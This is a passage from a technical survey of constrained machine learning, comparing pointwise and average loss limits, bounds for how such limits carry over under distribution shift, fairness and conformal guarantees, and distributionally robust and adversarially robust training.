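The fiftyfold difference in CVaR for re-ranking exaggerates the advantage of pointwise limits, because a ranking model's scores have no natural unit. Multiplying all scores by ten would leave the ranking unchanged and make the CVaR ten times as large. The models trained with average limits used a much larger scale, with mean slacks between −59 and −155, compared with −1.8 and −3.8 for the pointwise models. Dividing the CVaR by the size of the mean slack leaves pointwise limits with a clear but much smaller advantage, at 0.4 compared with 0.9 to 1.9 for average limits.

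Measures that depend only on the order of the passages avoid this problem. The mean reciprocal rank gives a query a score of 1 if the relevant passage comes first, ½ if it comes second, and so on.

| Training | Mean reciprocal rank | Mean length of the top three passages (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance only | 0.740 | 73.6 |
| Average limit, margin 100 | 0.637 | 64.2 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.619 | 71.5 |
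| Pointwise limit, margin 3 | 0.743 | 67.0 |
| Pointwise limit, margin 1 | 0.727 | 62.1 |

With a margin of 3, the pointwise model ranked shorter passages at the top than the model trained for relevance alone, with no loss of relevance. With a margin of 1, it beat the average-limit model on both measures. This is the strongest evidence for pointwise limits in the three tasks, because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores or on comparing objectives across different limits.

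Hounie and colleagues also report that raising a fixed penalty leaves the large violations mostly unchanged, but their detailed results contradict this. As the weight rose from 0.1 to 10, the CVaR fell from 224 to 21. Raising the penalty was still a bad way to reduce large violations, because the objective rose from 2.4 to 81.5 and the ranking remained poor.

Part of the benefit comes from the augmented Lagrangian. With pointwise limits and the ordinary Lagrangian, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.711 at best and fell to 0.488 when the multipliers' step size was too small. With the augmented Lagrangian, it stayed between 0.724 and 0.743 over the step sizes tested. Keeping a multiplier for every example took no noticeable extra time.

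In tool calling, the models differed mainly in how evenly they performed. The F1 score for a category combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's answers in that category that are right.

| Model and training | Tool call | Follow-up question | Unable to answer | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, average limit | 77.1 | 60.2 ± 12.1 | 87.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama, pointwise limit | 79.3 | 77.2 ± 0.3 | 79.1 | 78.5 |
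| xLAM, average limit | 84.1 | 75.8 ± 0.5 | 86.2 | 82.0 |
| xLAM, pointwise limit | 83.6 | 80.9 ± 0.4 | 86.1 | 83.5 |

On Llama, the average limit worked well when the model should have said it could not answer, and poorly when it should have asked a follow-up question. The pointwise limit made results nearly equal across the three categories, but lost 8 points in the category where the average limit did best. On xLAM, a model built for tool use, the pointwise limit gained 5 points on follow-up questions and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

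CPO, a preference-training method that adds a fixed penalty to keep the preferred response likely, had a higher mean F1 than pointwise training on Llama, at 80.1. On xLAM, it scored lower than pointwise training, at 78.7, and varied more between runs. Hounie and colleagues tuned all the methods on Llama and reused the settings for xLAM.

### Predicting whether agent workflows succeed

Boero and colleagues tested pointwise limits using a classification task from FLORA-Bench. The classifier takes as input a coding problem and a graph of an agentic workflow, a group of AI agents that pass parts of a task to one another. It predicts whether the workflow will solve the problem. The coding problems come from two collections, MBPP and HumanEval, and HumanEval supplies far fewer training examples.

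The objective is the average cross-entropy, and the pointwise constraint limits the cross-entropy on each case. The baseline is ordinary training, which minimizes the average cross-entropy without this constraint. Adding a limit on the average would change nothing here, because the predictor with the lowest average cross-entropy already meets any such limit that can be met.

Over ten runs, training with pointwise limits kept nearly all test losses below 1.5. A loss below 1.5 means the classifier gave the right label a probability of at least 22%. Ordinary training produced lower losses on the easy cases and higher losses on the hardest. As the sensitivity theory predicts, the multipliers were larger for the scarcer HumanEval examples.

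Boero and colleagues also capped the multipliers at 1 and compared the results with ordinary training on each source.

| Source | Change in test loss | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (scarce) | −11.2% | +10.0% |
| MBPP (common) | +41.1% | −0.7% |

These are relative changes, so an accuracy of 60% on HumanEval would rise to 66%. The loss on MBPP can rise by 41% with almost no effect on accuracy because cross-entropy also measures confidence. If the classifier lowers the probability of a right label from 95% to 93%, the loss rises about 41%, from 0.051 to 0.073, but the predicted label stays the same. Boero and colleagues conclude that the extra confidence has little practical value. This is reasonable if a user needs only a yes or no, but less so if the user ranks workflows by their predicted chance of success.

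Boero and colleagues do not report results for a separate average limit on HumanEval, which would be a natural comparison because the source of every example is known. Their experiment therefore shows that pointwise limits help a scarce group without using its label, but it does not show that they help more than a limit designed for that group.

### Limits without an objective, and limits from physics

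In *Feasible Learning*, Ramirez, Hounie and colleagues (2025) remove the objective and accept any network whose loss is below a limit on every training example. They tested this on image classification, age estimation and preference training for language models. Average performance was close to that of ordinary training, and fewer examples had very high losses in both the training and test data. They do not claim that their method is better than ordinary training, since the right balance between average and worst cases depends on the application.

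The simplest example fits polynomials to a cosine wave with added noise. High-degree polynomials trained on the average error followed the noise. Polynomials whose error only had to stay within one standard deviation of the noise at every point were smoother. But the polynomials that followed the noise also met these pointwise limits, so the smoother result depended partly on which feasible solution the algorithm found. Results also depend on the algorithm in this way for any network large enough to fit all its training data.

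In electricity grids, the requirements come from physics, and averaging them makes little sense. Spare capacity on a power line at noon does not make up for an overload in the evening. Optimal power flow means choosing generator outputs that meet demand at the lowest cost while keeping voltages, line loads and phase angles within their limits. In 2025, Owerko and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict these outputs under pointwise constraints. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) uses the same network on IEEE30, a small standard test grid. Each demand pattern has its own multipliers, and those for power balance can be negative because it is an equality constraint.

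### Tests on other data

Most of these experiments draw their test data from the same sources as their training data, so they measure how well a requirement holds on new cases of the same kind. The safety experiment is a partial exception, because Hounie and colleagues trained on BeaverTails and also tested on PKU-SafeRLHF, where a separate classifier judged whether each response was harmless. This change of data is modest, since the teams behind the two datasets overlap.

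At full refusal, the pointwise and average models did equally well on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 96.6% and 96.4% harmless responses. At partial refusal, their ranking depended on the dataset. The relaxed pointwise model with β = 20 refused slightly more BeaverTails prompts than the average model with a limit of −0.28, and it was more helpful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, only 76.6% of its responses were harmless, compared with 88.0% for the average model.

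Hounie and colleagues also report two failures where the training and test data came from the same source. In early experiments that trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself, pointwise limits changed the distribution of losses on the training examples but hardly changed it on held-out examples. They then built the BeaverTails training set, so the main safety results come from data they chose after this failure. In the second case, a model trained with pointwise limits ranked 5% more training pairs of responses correctly than one trained with SimPO, another preference-training method, but the two models ranked equally many test pairs correctly.

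The language models have 1 to 7 billion parameters, or fewer in the re-ranking experiments, which is small by current standards. It is unclear whether the advantages would persist in much larger models, which can more easily meet every limit on the training data by memorising it.

None of the comparisons deliberately varies the mix of cases after training, for example by raising the share of harmful prompts or HumanEval problems. A rough calculation from the separate HumanEval and MBPP results suggests that capped pointwise training would have higher overall accuracy than ordinary training whenever HumanEval made up more than about 6.5% of cases. This assumes that ordinary training is equally accurate on both sources and that only the mix changes, not the problems within each source.

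## Whether feasibility carries over to a different distribution

Suppose a predictor meets its limits on one hospital's patients, who come from a distribution D, and a second hospital wants to use it without retraining. The second hospital's patients come from a different distribution, D′. Whether the predictor still meets the limits there depends on the kind of limit and on how D′ differs from D.

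The inputs may differ. The second hospital may see older patients, for example, although a given scan is as likely to show cancer there as at the first. This is called covariate shift. The shares of certain groups, such as smokers, may also differ while the patients within each group are alike across the hospitals. If the groups are the labels themselves, the change is called label shift. Cancer may be more common at the second hospital, for example, but look the same on a scan. The labels may also differ for the same inputs, perhaps because the hospitals follow different diagnostic guidelines.

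These changes can overlap. If the predictor's inputs do not include smoking status, a larger share of smokers also makes cancer more likely for a given scan.

### Rules for carrying a limit over

The density ratio w(z) is how many times as likely a pair z = (x, y) is under D′ as under D. D′ is absolutely continuous with respect to D if every set with probability zero under D also has probability zero under D′. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to the same set. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn D into D′.

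| Known on D | Known about D′ | Guaranteed on D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at most c almost everywhere | Absolutely continuous | Loss at most c almost everywhere |
| Violation probability ε | Density ratio at most W | Violation probability at most Wε |
| Violation probability ε | Total variation at most ρ | Violation probability at most ε + ρ |
| Average a, losses between 0 and B | Total variation at most ρ | Average at most a + Bρ |
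| Average a, loss L-Lipschitz | Wasserstein distance at most r | Average at most a + Lr |

A loss is L-Lipschitz if moving a case by some distance changes its loss by at most L times that distance. Let V be the set of pairs that violate the limit.

- If D gives V probability zero, absolute continuity means that D′ does too.
- The probability of V under D′ is the average over D of a quantity that equals w on V and 0 elsewhere. If w is at most W, this average is at most Wε.
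- No set gains more than ρ in probability, so V doesn't either.
- The average of a loss between 0 and B is the area under the curve P(Z > t) as t runs from 0 to B. The curve rises by at most ρ at each t, so the area grows by at most Bρ.
- Moving the cases of D as economically as possible turns them into D′ with an average move of r, which changes the average loss by at most Lr.

Absolute continuity is both necessary and sufficient in the first rule. If a set has positive probability under D′ but zero probability under D, a predictor can satisfy the limit almost everywhere under D and violate it on that whole set, as with the six-year-old patients.

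The Wasserstein rule cannot be improved in general. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, use the loss |1 − θz| with every training case at z = 1. Training picks θ = 1, which gives zero loss. If every case then moves to z = 1.3, the Wasserstein distance and the loss are both 0.3.

A small Wasserstein distance gives no protection against small violations, however. If every loss is exactly at the limit, a tiny move can turn every case into a violation. It does restrict large ones, since

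P′(Z > c + t) ≤ ε + Lr/t for every t > 0,

where P′ is probability under D′. A case that met the limit has to move by more than t/L to exceed it by more than t, and by Markov's inequality at most a share Lr/t of the cases can move that far.

### A pointwise limit is an average limit on many distributions

For sets of distributions defined by density ratios, the worst average has an exact formula:

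- Over all D′ that are absolutely continuous with respect to D, the largest average loss is the essential supremum of the loss.
- Over all D′ with a density ratio of at most 1/α, the largest average loss is the CVaR of the worst share α.

("Largest" means the smallest upper bound, which no single D′ may reach exactly.)

In the second case, the average is largest when the worst cases get the highest permitted weight, 1/α. The total probability reaches 1 once this weighting covers the worst share α, so the largest average is the mean loss over that share. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) uses this identity to show that minimising CVaR also protects a decision-maker whose modelled probability for a course of events is wrong by a factor of up to 1/α.

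Without a cap on the density ratio, D′ can consist entirely of cases whose losses lie just below the essential supremum, because D gives such cases some positive probability p. CVaR approaches the essential supremum as α shrinks for the same reason, since the worst share α contains only such cases once α is below p. *CapOptix* (2025), a paper on capacity-market pricing, proves the limit this way.

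A pointwise limit on D is equivalent to an average limit on every distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to D. A CVaR limit on D with α = 10% is equivalent to an average limit on every distribution that makes no case more than ten times as likely as it is under D. An ordinary average limit on D constrains the average only under D.

The multipliers of a pointwise constraint determine one of these distributions. Boero and colleagues treat the multiplier λ★ as a reweighting of the data, and dividing it by its average gives the density ratio of a new distribution. In a convex problem with a unique solution, an average limit on that distribution would give the same predictor as the pointwise limit on D. A very large multiplier means that the pointwise limit acts like an average limit on a distribution very different from the one that produced the sample.

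In the earlier example with two groups, the loss is 0.1 on 90% of cases and 0.9 on the other 10%, and the limit is 0.2. If the minority's share changes to s, the average loss is 0.1 + 0.8s.

| Minority share under D′ | Largest density ratio | Total variation | Average loss | Violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 10% |
| 12.5% | 1.25 | 0.025 | 0.20 | 12.5% |
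| 30% | 3 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 30% |
| 100% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |

The predictor violates the average limit once the minority exceeds 12.5% of cases. At that share the density ratio is 1.25, which corresponds to α = 80%, the smallest α at which the CVaR limit of 0.2 held. At a share of 30%, the density ratio is 3, which corresponds to α = 1/3, and the formula 0.1 + 0.08/α gives exactly the 0.34 in the table. Both rules for the violation probability are also exact here, since the density ratio rule gives 3 × 10% = 30% and the total variation rule gives 10% + 20% = 30%. With B = 0.9, the total variation rule for averages gives 0.18 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36, slightly above the actual 0.34.

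### Why approximate feasibility may not carry over

A predictor learned from a finite sample usually has a small violation probability ε under D. If ε is positive, the violation probability can rise to 100% under a distribution D′ that is absolutely continuous with respect to D. This happens, for example, when D′ is D restricted to the violating cases. The violation probability under D′ depends on how much more likely D′ makes those cases than D does.

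The earlier problem with the constraint θ ≤ x is an extreme example. Suppose the training data have the distribution function F(x) = exp(1 − 1/x) and the new data are uniform between 0 and 1. The table lists the violations on uniform data alongside the earlier bounds, which hold with 95% confidence.

| Training samples | θ at most | Violations on the training distribution | Violations on the uniform distribution |
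|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.147 | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.073 | 0.0003% | 7.3% |

The two distributions are mutually absolutely continuous, so the exact solution θ = 0 is feasible on both. The learned predictor may still violate the constraint on almost 15% of cases drawn from the uniform distribution. A thousand times more training data reduces the violation probability a thousandfold on the training distribution, but only halves it on the uniform distribution.

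The density ratio of the uniform distribution to the training distribution is x² exp(1/x − 1), which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so the rule with W gives no bound. The total variation distance is about 0.20, so the other rule bounds the violation probability at about 21%. In the opposite direction, the density of F is never more than 1.47 times the uniform density, so a predictor with a violation probability of 0.3% on uniform data has a violation probability of at most 0.44% under F.

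After the change, θ = 0.147 would still satisfy a limit of 0 on the average of the same loss. The average of θ − x rises from −0.45 to −0.35, by exactly the Wasserstein distance of 0.10, and stays far below the limit.

Someone who can bound the density ratio in advance by some W can set a stricter limit on D to allow for it. If W is 10, for example, the violation probability on D has to be at most 0.1% to guarantee at most 1% on every distribution within the bound. In the scenario approach, this takes about ten times as many samples as a limit of 1% on D alone. The choice of W is hard to justify, because the ratio matters most where D has the fewest cases.

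### Changed group shares

If only the shares of known groups change, a separate limit on each group's average keeps the predictor feasible. The overall average is the sum of each group's share times its average, so if every group's average is at most c, the overall average is also at most c, whatever the shares.

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) bases its definition of fairness on this fact. In its example, a model predicts a positive outcome for 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. If group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall rate is 0.8 − 0.4π, so it can change by at most 0.4 as π varies. This maximum change equals the gap between the two groups' rates, the usual measure of a predictor's distance from demographic parity. If the two rates are equal, the overall rate is the same for every π.

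The gap does not depend on π, so a limit on the gap carries over unchanged to any mix. All this assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. If a bank opens branches in another region, the women who apply there may have different incomes from the women in its old data, and both the gap and the groups' averages may change.

### Fairness limits when the groups themselves change

The first general bounds for this case come from Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*. Consider a classifier that approves a share β_g of each of two groups g. Let w_g be the density ratio of the inputs within group g. Then

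new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g √(β_g(1 − β_g) · Var(w_g)),

where the gap is the difference between the two approval rates and Var is the variance under the old distribution. The change in a group's approval rate is the covariance between w_g and the decision, and a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. A yes-or-no decision with approval rate β has variance β(1 − β), which gives the formula.

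If both approval rates are 50% and both ratios have variance 0.04, each group can add 10 percentage points to the gap, so a gap of zero could grow to 20 points. With approval rates of 10%, it could grow to 12 points. Chen and colleagues state the result for covariate shift, but the argument also works when the labels change, because approval rates do not depend on the true labels.

Their second bound covers label shift. Suppose the share of people in group g who are truly qualified changes by at most B_g, while the features of qualified and unqualified people within each group stay as they were. The approval rate of a group is a weighted average of its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so

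new gap ≤ old gap + Σ_g B_g × |true positive rate − false positive rate|.

If a classifier approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people in both groups, and each group's share of qualified people changes by up to 10 points, the gap between the groups' approval rates can grow by up to 12 points. An accurate classifier is more exposed to this change than a random one because its approvals depend on whether people are qualified. The 12-point bound covers the case where the two approval rates move in opposite directions. If both rise by 6 points, the gap does not change, and the bound is far too pessimistic.

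Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. This kind of label shift does not affect it, because each rate depends only on the features of people with a given label.

Chen and colleagues tested their bounds on 1,599,229 records from the American Community Survey, covering all fifty US states from 2014 to 2018. The classifiers predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the groups were women and men. A statistical test suggested that the features change more than the label between states, while the label changes more than the features within a state over time. They therefore used the covariate-shift bound for classifiers trained in one state and applied in another, and the label-shift bound for classifiers trained on 2014 data and applied to 2018 data.

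The label-shift bound overestimated the real change over time but had the right order of magnitude. Between states, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some decision thresholds. Neither assumption held exactly in these data, so the agreement is encouraging but not a guarantee. Chen and colleagues also warn that the two bounds cannot simply be combined when features and labels shift together.

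A newer certificate uses the Wasserstein distance. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, assume that group membership and labels stay fixed, so that only people's other features can move. If nobody's features move by as much as r, only people within r of the decision boundary can receive a different decision, and

new gap ≤ old gap + (share of people within r of the boundary) / (share of the smaller group).

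If 2% of people are that close to the boundary and the smaller group is 10% of the population, the gap can grow by 20 percentage points. The certificate is therefore much weaker when one group is a small minority.

They also prove that, with enough data, the worst gap over a Wasserstein ball around the sample is at least the true gap in the population that produced the sample. This guarantee covers sampling error, but covering a real shift as well requires a larger ball. In their main test, they trained 10,000 classifiers on samples of 1,000 credit applications and compared the worst-case estimates with the gap on the full dataset. The estimates were usually higher, but this is evidence about small samples more than about new populations.

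### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction sets a threshold by ranking past cases, and guarantees a success rate for the next case without assumptions about the form of the distribution. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) uses it to decide when an optimisation program can stop searching. A neural network estimates how far the current solution is from the best one, and the program stops when the estimate falls below the threshold. With 100 calibration problems, a threshold that works on 96 of them works on a new problem with probability at least 96/101 (about 95%), because the new problem is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the ranking.

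If the new problem comes from a distribution within total variation ρ of the old one, their guarantee falls from 1 − α to

1 − α − ρ,

where α is the permitted failure rate. For any given threshold, success is a set of problems, and no set can lose more than ρ in probability. This is the same rule as for violation probabilities. With α = 5% and ρ = 0.1, the guarantee is 85%.

That figure is an average over possible calibration sets. For the set a user has, the guarantee is lower by a further √(ln(2/δ)/2c), where c is the number of calibration problems and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With c = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.14, more than the loss from the shift. Clarke and Stellato prove the result for any ρ but do not explain how a user would find ρ, and they still list distribution shift among the limitations of their method.

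*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) applies the same rule to shifts that the predictor itself causes, as when loan applicants adapt to a bank's scoring model. It freezes the predictor before collecting the calibration data, so those data already reflect the shift.

For language models, *C-GRPO* (2026) reports that measured success rates stayed above the bound in every test, including one that calibrated a model on school mathematics and tested it on the hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. This proves little when the distance is large, because the bound is then low. For example, a target of 88% gives no guarantee at ρ = 0.88.

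### New inputs and changed labels

None of these rules gives a useful guarantee on inputs that D never produces without an assumption about how the predictor behaves on them. The density ratio is infinite on such inputs. Total variation remains finite, but the bound counts every such input as a violation. If 5% of the second hospital's patients are children and the first hospital treated none, the bound on the violation probability rises by at least 5 percentage points, even if the predictor satisfies the constraint for every child.

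The Wasserstein distance still has a useful value when the supports differ, and Ehyaei and colleagues choose it partly for that reason. The bound then depends on the Lipschitz constant. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes such a constant from the network's weights, or with a tool that bounds its outputs, and multiplies it by a bound on how far the inputs have moved. This certifies how fast the predictions can change, but the paper explicitly assumes, rather than certifies, that the distribution of labels given the inputs stays the same.

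If that assumption fails, it is impossible to tell from unlabelled data. Suppose the two hospitals usually diagnose the same scan in opposite ways, as in the earlier example of conflicting requirements. A predictor that always answers "cancer" then has an error of 10% at the first hospital and 90% at the second. The total variation rule still holds for pairs of scans and diagnoses, since the distance is 0.8 and the error rises by exactly 0.8. But measuring that distance requires diagnoses from the second hospital.

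An exact pointwise limit still holds after such a change if both diagnoses already occurred for that scan under D, because the change then adds no new pairs of scan and diagnosis. But the limit must be loose enough to hold for either diagnosis, as with the mislabelled scans.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between repairable and unrepairable shifts. Their system sorts customers' requests by intent and answers only when it is confident, with a default target of 90% precision. When the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%, precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data with the exact new shares raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% of requests at 86.7% precision, below the target.

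They then changed how often the answers were right without changing the inputs. The density ratios of the inputs are then all 1, so reweighting has no effect. At a severity of 5%, newly labelled data restored precision to 91.3%, with about half of the requests answered. At 10%, recalibration could not certify any answers. Monitoring was too slow to replace new labels, since 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% shift only 11.3% of the time.

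Li and colleagues note that reliable learning is generally impossible when the shift is arbitrary and nothing is known about it. Every rule here relies on outside knowledge, whether a bound on a distance, the new group shares, or an assumption that the labels have not changed.

### Requirements that need no labels

Some requirements do not involve the right answer. The predictor's outputs alone can reveal counterexamples to invariance, such as a loan estimate that moves too far when the applicant's recorded gender changes. Checking demographic parity requires knowing each applicant's group, but not whether the applicant later repaid. Checking a limit on refusals requires somebody to sort the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, but does not require reference answers. For the power grid, the network's known equations determine whether a predicted setting overloads a line.

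Whether such a requirement holds at an input depends only on that input and the predictor, so a change in the distribution of labels given inputs cannot affect it. The transfer rules therefore need only the distance between the input distributions. The user can instead run the earlier fresh-data test on unlabelled cases from D′. This works for any difference between D and D′, even if D′ includes inputs outside the support of D.

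This helps a bank considerably, because it receives applications every day but may wait years to learn whether borrowers repay. Requirements on error rates, including equalized odds, do need labels from D′, although not very many for a single limit.

A requirement that doesn't depend on labels can also hold while the predictor becomes useless. A loan model that ignores gender will still ignore it in a recession, when its estimates of repayment may be badly wrong.

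## Training for distributions that have not been sampled

The transfer rules describe how much of a limit still holds after the distribution changes. A learner can also plan for the change by choosing a set of possible new distributions and imposing the limit on all of them during training. Someone has to describe these distributions, because there are no data from them. The description may be a maximum distance from the observed data, a set of permitted changes to each input, a model of how domains such as hospitals differ, or a probability distribution over domains.

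### Every distribution within a given distance

An ambiguity set is a set of distributions over which a requirement must hold, usually all those within some distance r of the training sample. A distributionally robust average limit requires

E′[ℓ(f(x), y)] ≤ c for every distribution D′ in the ambiguity set,

where E′ is the average over D′. If the set contains every D′ whose density ratio is at most W, this is a CVaR limit on the worst share 1/W of the sampled cases, and training needs nothing new. But such a set contains only cases that D can already produce. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions with new cases near the old ones. For a loss that is L-Lipschitz, lowering the limit on the sample average from c to c − Lr is enough to cover the whole ball.

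Limits on the violation probability need a different calculation, which Pourahmadi, Boomsma and Pinson (2026) use in *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* to train rules for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to switch on a generator. Each rule computes a weighted sum of the inputs and outputs yes if the sum exceeds 0.5. Training chooses the weights together with a feasible decision for each training scenario.

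In the smallest example, the rule takes a number θ and should output x = 1 whenever the constraint θ + x ≤ 2 allows it, and x = 0 otherwise. All ten training values of θ lie between 0 and 1, so x = 1 is always allowed and the ordinary rule learns to output it every time. In the shifted test set, four of the ten values exceed 1, and the ordinary rule violates the constraint on all four. The robust rule switches to x = 0 before θ reaches 1, so it outputs 0 for some training values where x = 1 was allowed.

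The robust rule must keep the violation probability at or below α for every distribution within Wasserstein distance r of the sample. Each of N training cases carries a probability of 1/N, and moving a case into violation costs its distance from the nearest violating point, multiplied by 1/N. The cheapest way to create violations with probability α is to move the closest cases. The requirement therefore holds when

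average distance to violation over the closest share α of cases ≥ r/α.

With x = 1 everywhere and α = 30%, the closest three cases are θ = 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90. Their distances from violation are 0, 0.025 and 0.05, so the largest permitted radius is 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.0075. If the rule chooses x = 0 for those three, the closest remaining cases are θ = 0.80, 0.65 and 0.45, and the permitted radius rises to 0.055. (This leaves out further constraints that keep the rule's weighted sum on the right side of 0.5.)

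The distances are (1 − θ)/2 rather than 1 − θ because the ball also lets an opponent change the decision x, even to a fractional value. Pourahmadi and colleagues allow this because the best decision for a new scenario has no formula that they could put into the constraint. Allowing it makes the ambiguity set larger than necessary and the rule more cautious.

### What caution costs and how to choose the radius

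Pourahmadi and colleagues tested the method on two simulated problems. In the staffing problem, a rule uses demand forecasts to assign 40 employees to 20 shifts, and each missing employee costs $500. Demand averages 40% of its peak in training and 77.5% in the shifted test. In the power problem, a rule decides when to run three generators, one of which is expensive and needed only when demand is high. The table gives total costs, including shortage penalties, per scenario for staffing and over 30 days for power.

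| Problem and test data | Imitating the best past decisions | Limits on the training scenarios | Limits on the whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffing, same distribution | $3,089 | $1,017 | $1,310 |
| Staffing, higher demand | $28,457 | $14,018 | $6,686 |
| Power, same distribution | $5,093 | $5,683 | $6,709 |
| Power, higher demand | $11,023 | $9,201 | $8,726 |

The paper's headline result is that the robust staffing rule saves 76.5% compared with imitation. The saving is 52.3% compared with a rule that imposes the same limits on the training scenarios only. When demand does not change, robustness raises costs by 29% in staffing and 18% in the power problem.

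Whether the robust rules are worth their extra cost depends on how often the shift occurs. Based on the table, the robust staffing rule is cheaper on average than the rule with limits on the training scenarios if more than about 4% of scenarios come from the high-demand distribution. The robust power rule is cheaper only if more than about 68% do. A user who cares more about avoiding blackouts than about money may still prefer it, since it reduced unmet demand after the shift by 70%.

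More training data was a poor substitute for planning for a distribution shift. Even when trained on 500 scenarios, the staffing rule without a ball cost 26% more after the distribution shift than the robust rule trained on 50.

These results are better than the formal guarantee, which does not cover the shifted staffing test. Pourahmadi and colleagues tried several radii, each a small fraction of the measured distance between the training and high-demand forecasts, and kept the one with the lowest cost on validation data, 0.011. The distance to the high-demand forecasts averaged 0.376 per shift, so the new distribution lies far outside the ball. They chose an α of 30%, the loosest value they tried, and it applies to each constraint separately. With 20 shifts, the guarantee would allow at least one shift to be understaffed in every scenario, even inside the ball.

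The distance between the training data and a test set from the same distribution is 0.005. A radius of 0.011 is only about twice that, so it is a natural size for protecting against sampling error. According to Li and colleagues, most guarantees for distributionally robust training require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows, which suits sampling error but not a real shift in the distribution.

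Li and colleagues instead bound the loss on a specific new distribution. Two terms in their bound depend on the ball's radius r. The first is L times the distance from the new distribution to the ball, which falls as r grows and is zero once the ball contains the new distribution. The second is the extra worst-case loss from enlarging the ball, which rises with r.

The second term can cancel the benefit of the first. In the earlier example with the loss |1 − θz| and every training case at z = 1, the two terms sum to the larger of the shift size and r, so a ball smaller than the shift does not improve the bound and a larger one makes it worse. Robust training also gives the same θ = 1 as ordinary training for every radius below 1.

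Robust satisficing replaces the radius with a reference loss τ. It finds the predictor whose average loss under any distribution exceeds τ by at most k times that distribution's distance from the sample, with k as small as possible. In the same example, τ = 0.2 gives θ = 0.8 and k = 0.8.

| Position of all new cases | Loss with θ = 1 | Loss with θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| z = 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.20 |
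| z = 1.3 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| z = 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The method helps here if the cases move up and hurts if they move down. When the user knows the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues recommend a ball with a radius of that size. Their bounds can favour satisficing when the user knows the direction but has badly underestimated the size.

### Changes to each input

An attacker who alters images creates a distribution that nobody can sample beforehand. In 2020, Chamon and Ribeiro trained a network on Fashion-MNIST that classified 93.5% of test images correctly. When an attack changed the pixels by at most 0.04, the network got every image wrong. They then retrained it with a limit on its average loss over a hypothetical "adversarial distribution". To sample this distribution, they ran a quick five-step attack on the images during training. They evaluated the network with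 a stronger attack that used 50 steps and ten restarts.

Training against larger changes made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, and its accuracy still fell abruptly as the attack grew stronger. When Chamon and Ribeiro drew the size of the changes from a distribution instead of fixing it, accuracy fell more gradually and was higher under attack, but slightly lower on clean images.

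Their theory does not quite fit this experiment. It assumes that a requirement distribution stays the same while the predictor changes, but an attack produces different images for each network. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, avoid the problem by putting the attack into the loss:

minimise E[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y)] subject to E[ℓ(f(x), y)] ≤ c.

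Here Δ is the set of permitted changes δ, and both averages are over the distribution that produced the data. The worst-case loss is now the objective and the loss on clean images is the constraint, the reverse of the 2020 arrangement. If a new distribution comes from applying permitted changes to the old cases, its average loss cannot exceed the value of the objective. Such distributions form an ambiguity set in which each case can move only by a change in Δ, whereas a Wasserstein radius limits only the average movement.

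The inner maximum is hard to compute for a neural network. It equals the smallest number t(x, y) for which ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ≤ t(x, y) at almost every δ, provided that the loss is continuous and Δ has no isolated points. This gives infinitely many constraints for each data point, hence "semi-infinite". Their multipliers form a probability density over the changes, and the maximum becomes the largest average loss that any density can produce. For densities with a bound on how concentrated they may be, the best one is

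λ(δ) = max(0, ℓ(f(x + δ), y) − μ) / γ,

where γ makes the total probability 1. A higher threshold μ concentrates the density on more harmful changes.

For example, suppose δ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss equals δ, so the worst loss is 1. Uniform sampling gives an average loss of 0.5. The density with μ = 0 gives 0.67, and the density with μ = 0.9 gives 0.97. No density gives exactly 1, because it would have to put all its probability on the single point δ = 1. In general, densities of this form only come arbitrarily close to the maximum, although Robey and colleagues claim that one attains it.

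Their algorithm, DALE, uses μ = 0 and repeats three steps.

1. Change each image in several small moves that increase the logarithm of its loss, add random noise to each move, and keep the total change inside Δ.
2. Update the network to reduce the loss on the changed images plus ν times the loss on the clean ones.
3. Raise the multiplier ν if the clean loss is above c and lower it otherwise.

Without the noise, the first step is essentially the standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD).

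The earlier guarantee for average limits with convex losses applies here if uniform convergence also holds for the worst-case loss. With only one constraint, violations by different minimisers cannot cancel, so some minimiser exceeds the clean limit by at most the sampling error. The theorem assumes that training finds the worst change to each image, which neither PGD nor the sampler can ensure.

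The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, where no pixel could change by more than 8/255 of its range.

| Training | Clean images | Under a 20-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% |
| On images altered by PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| MART, an earlier penalty method | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, limit 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
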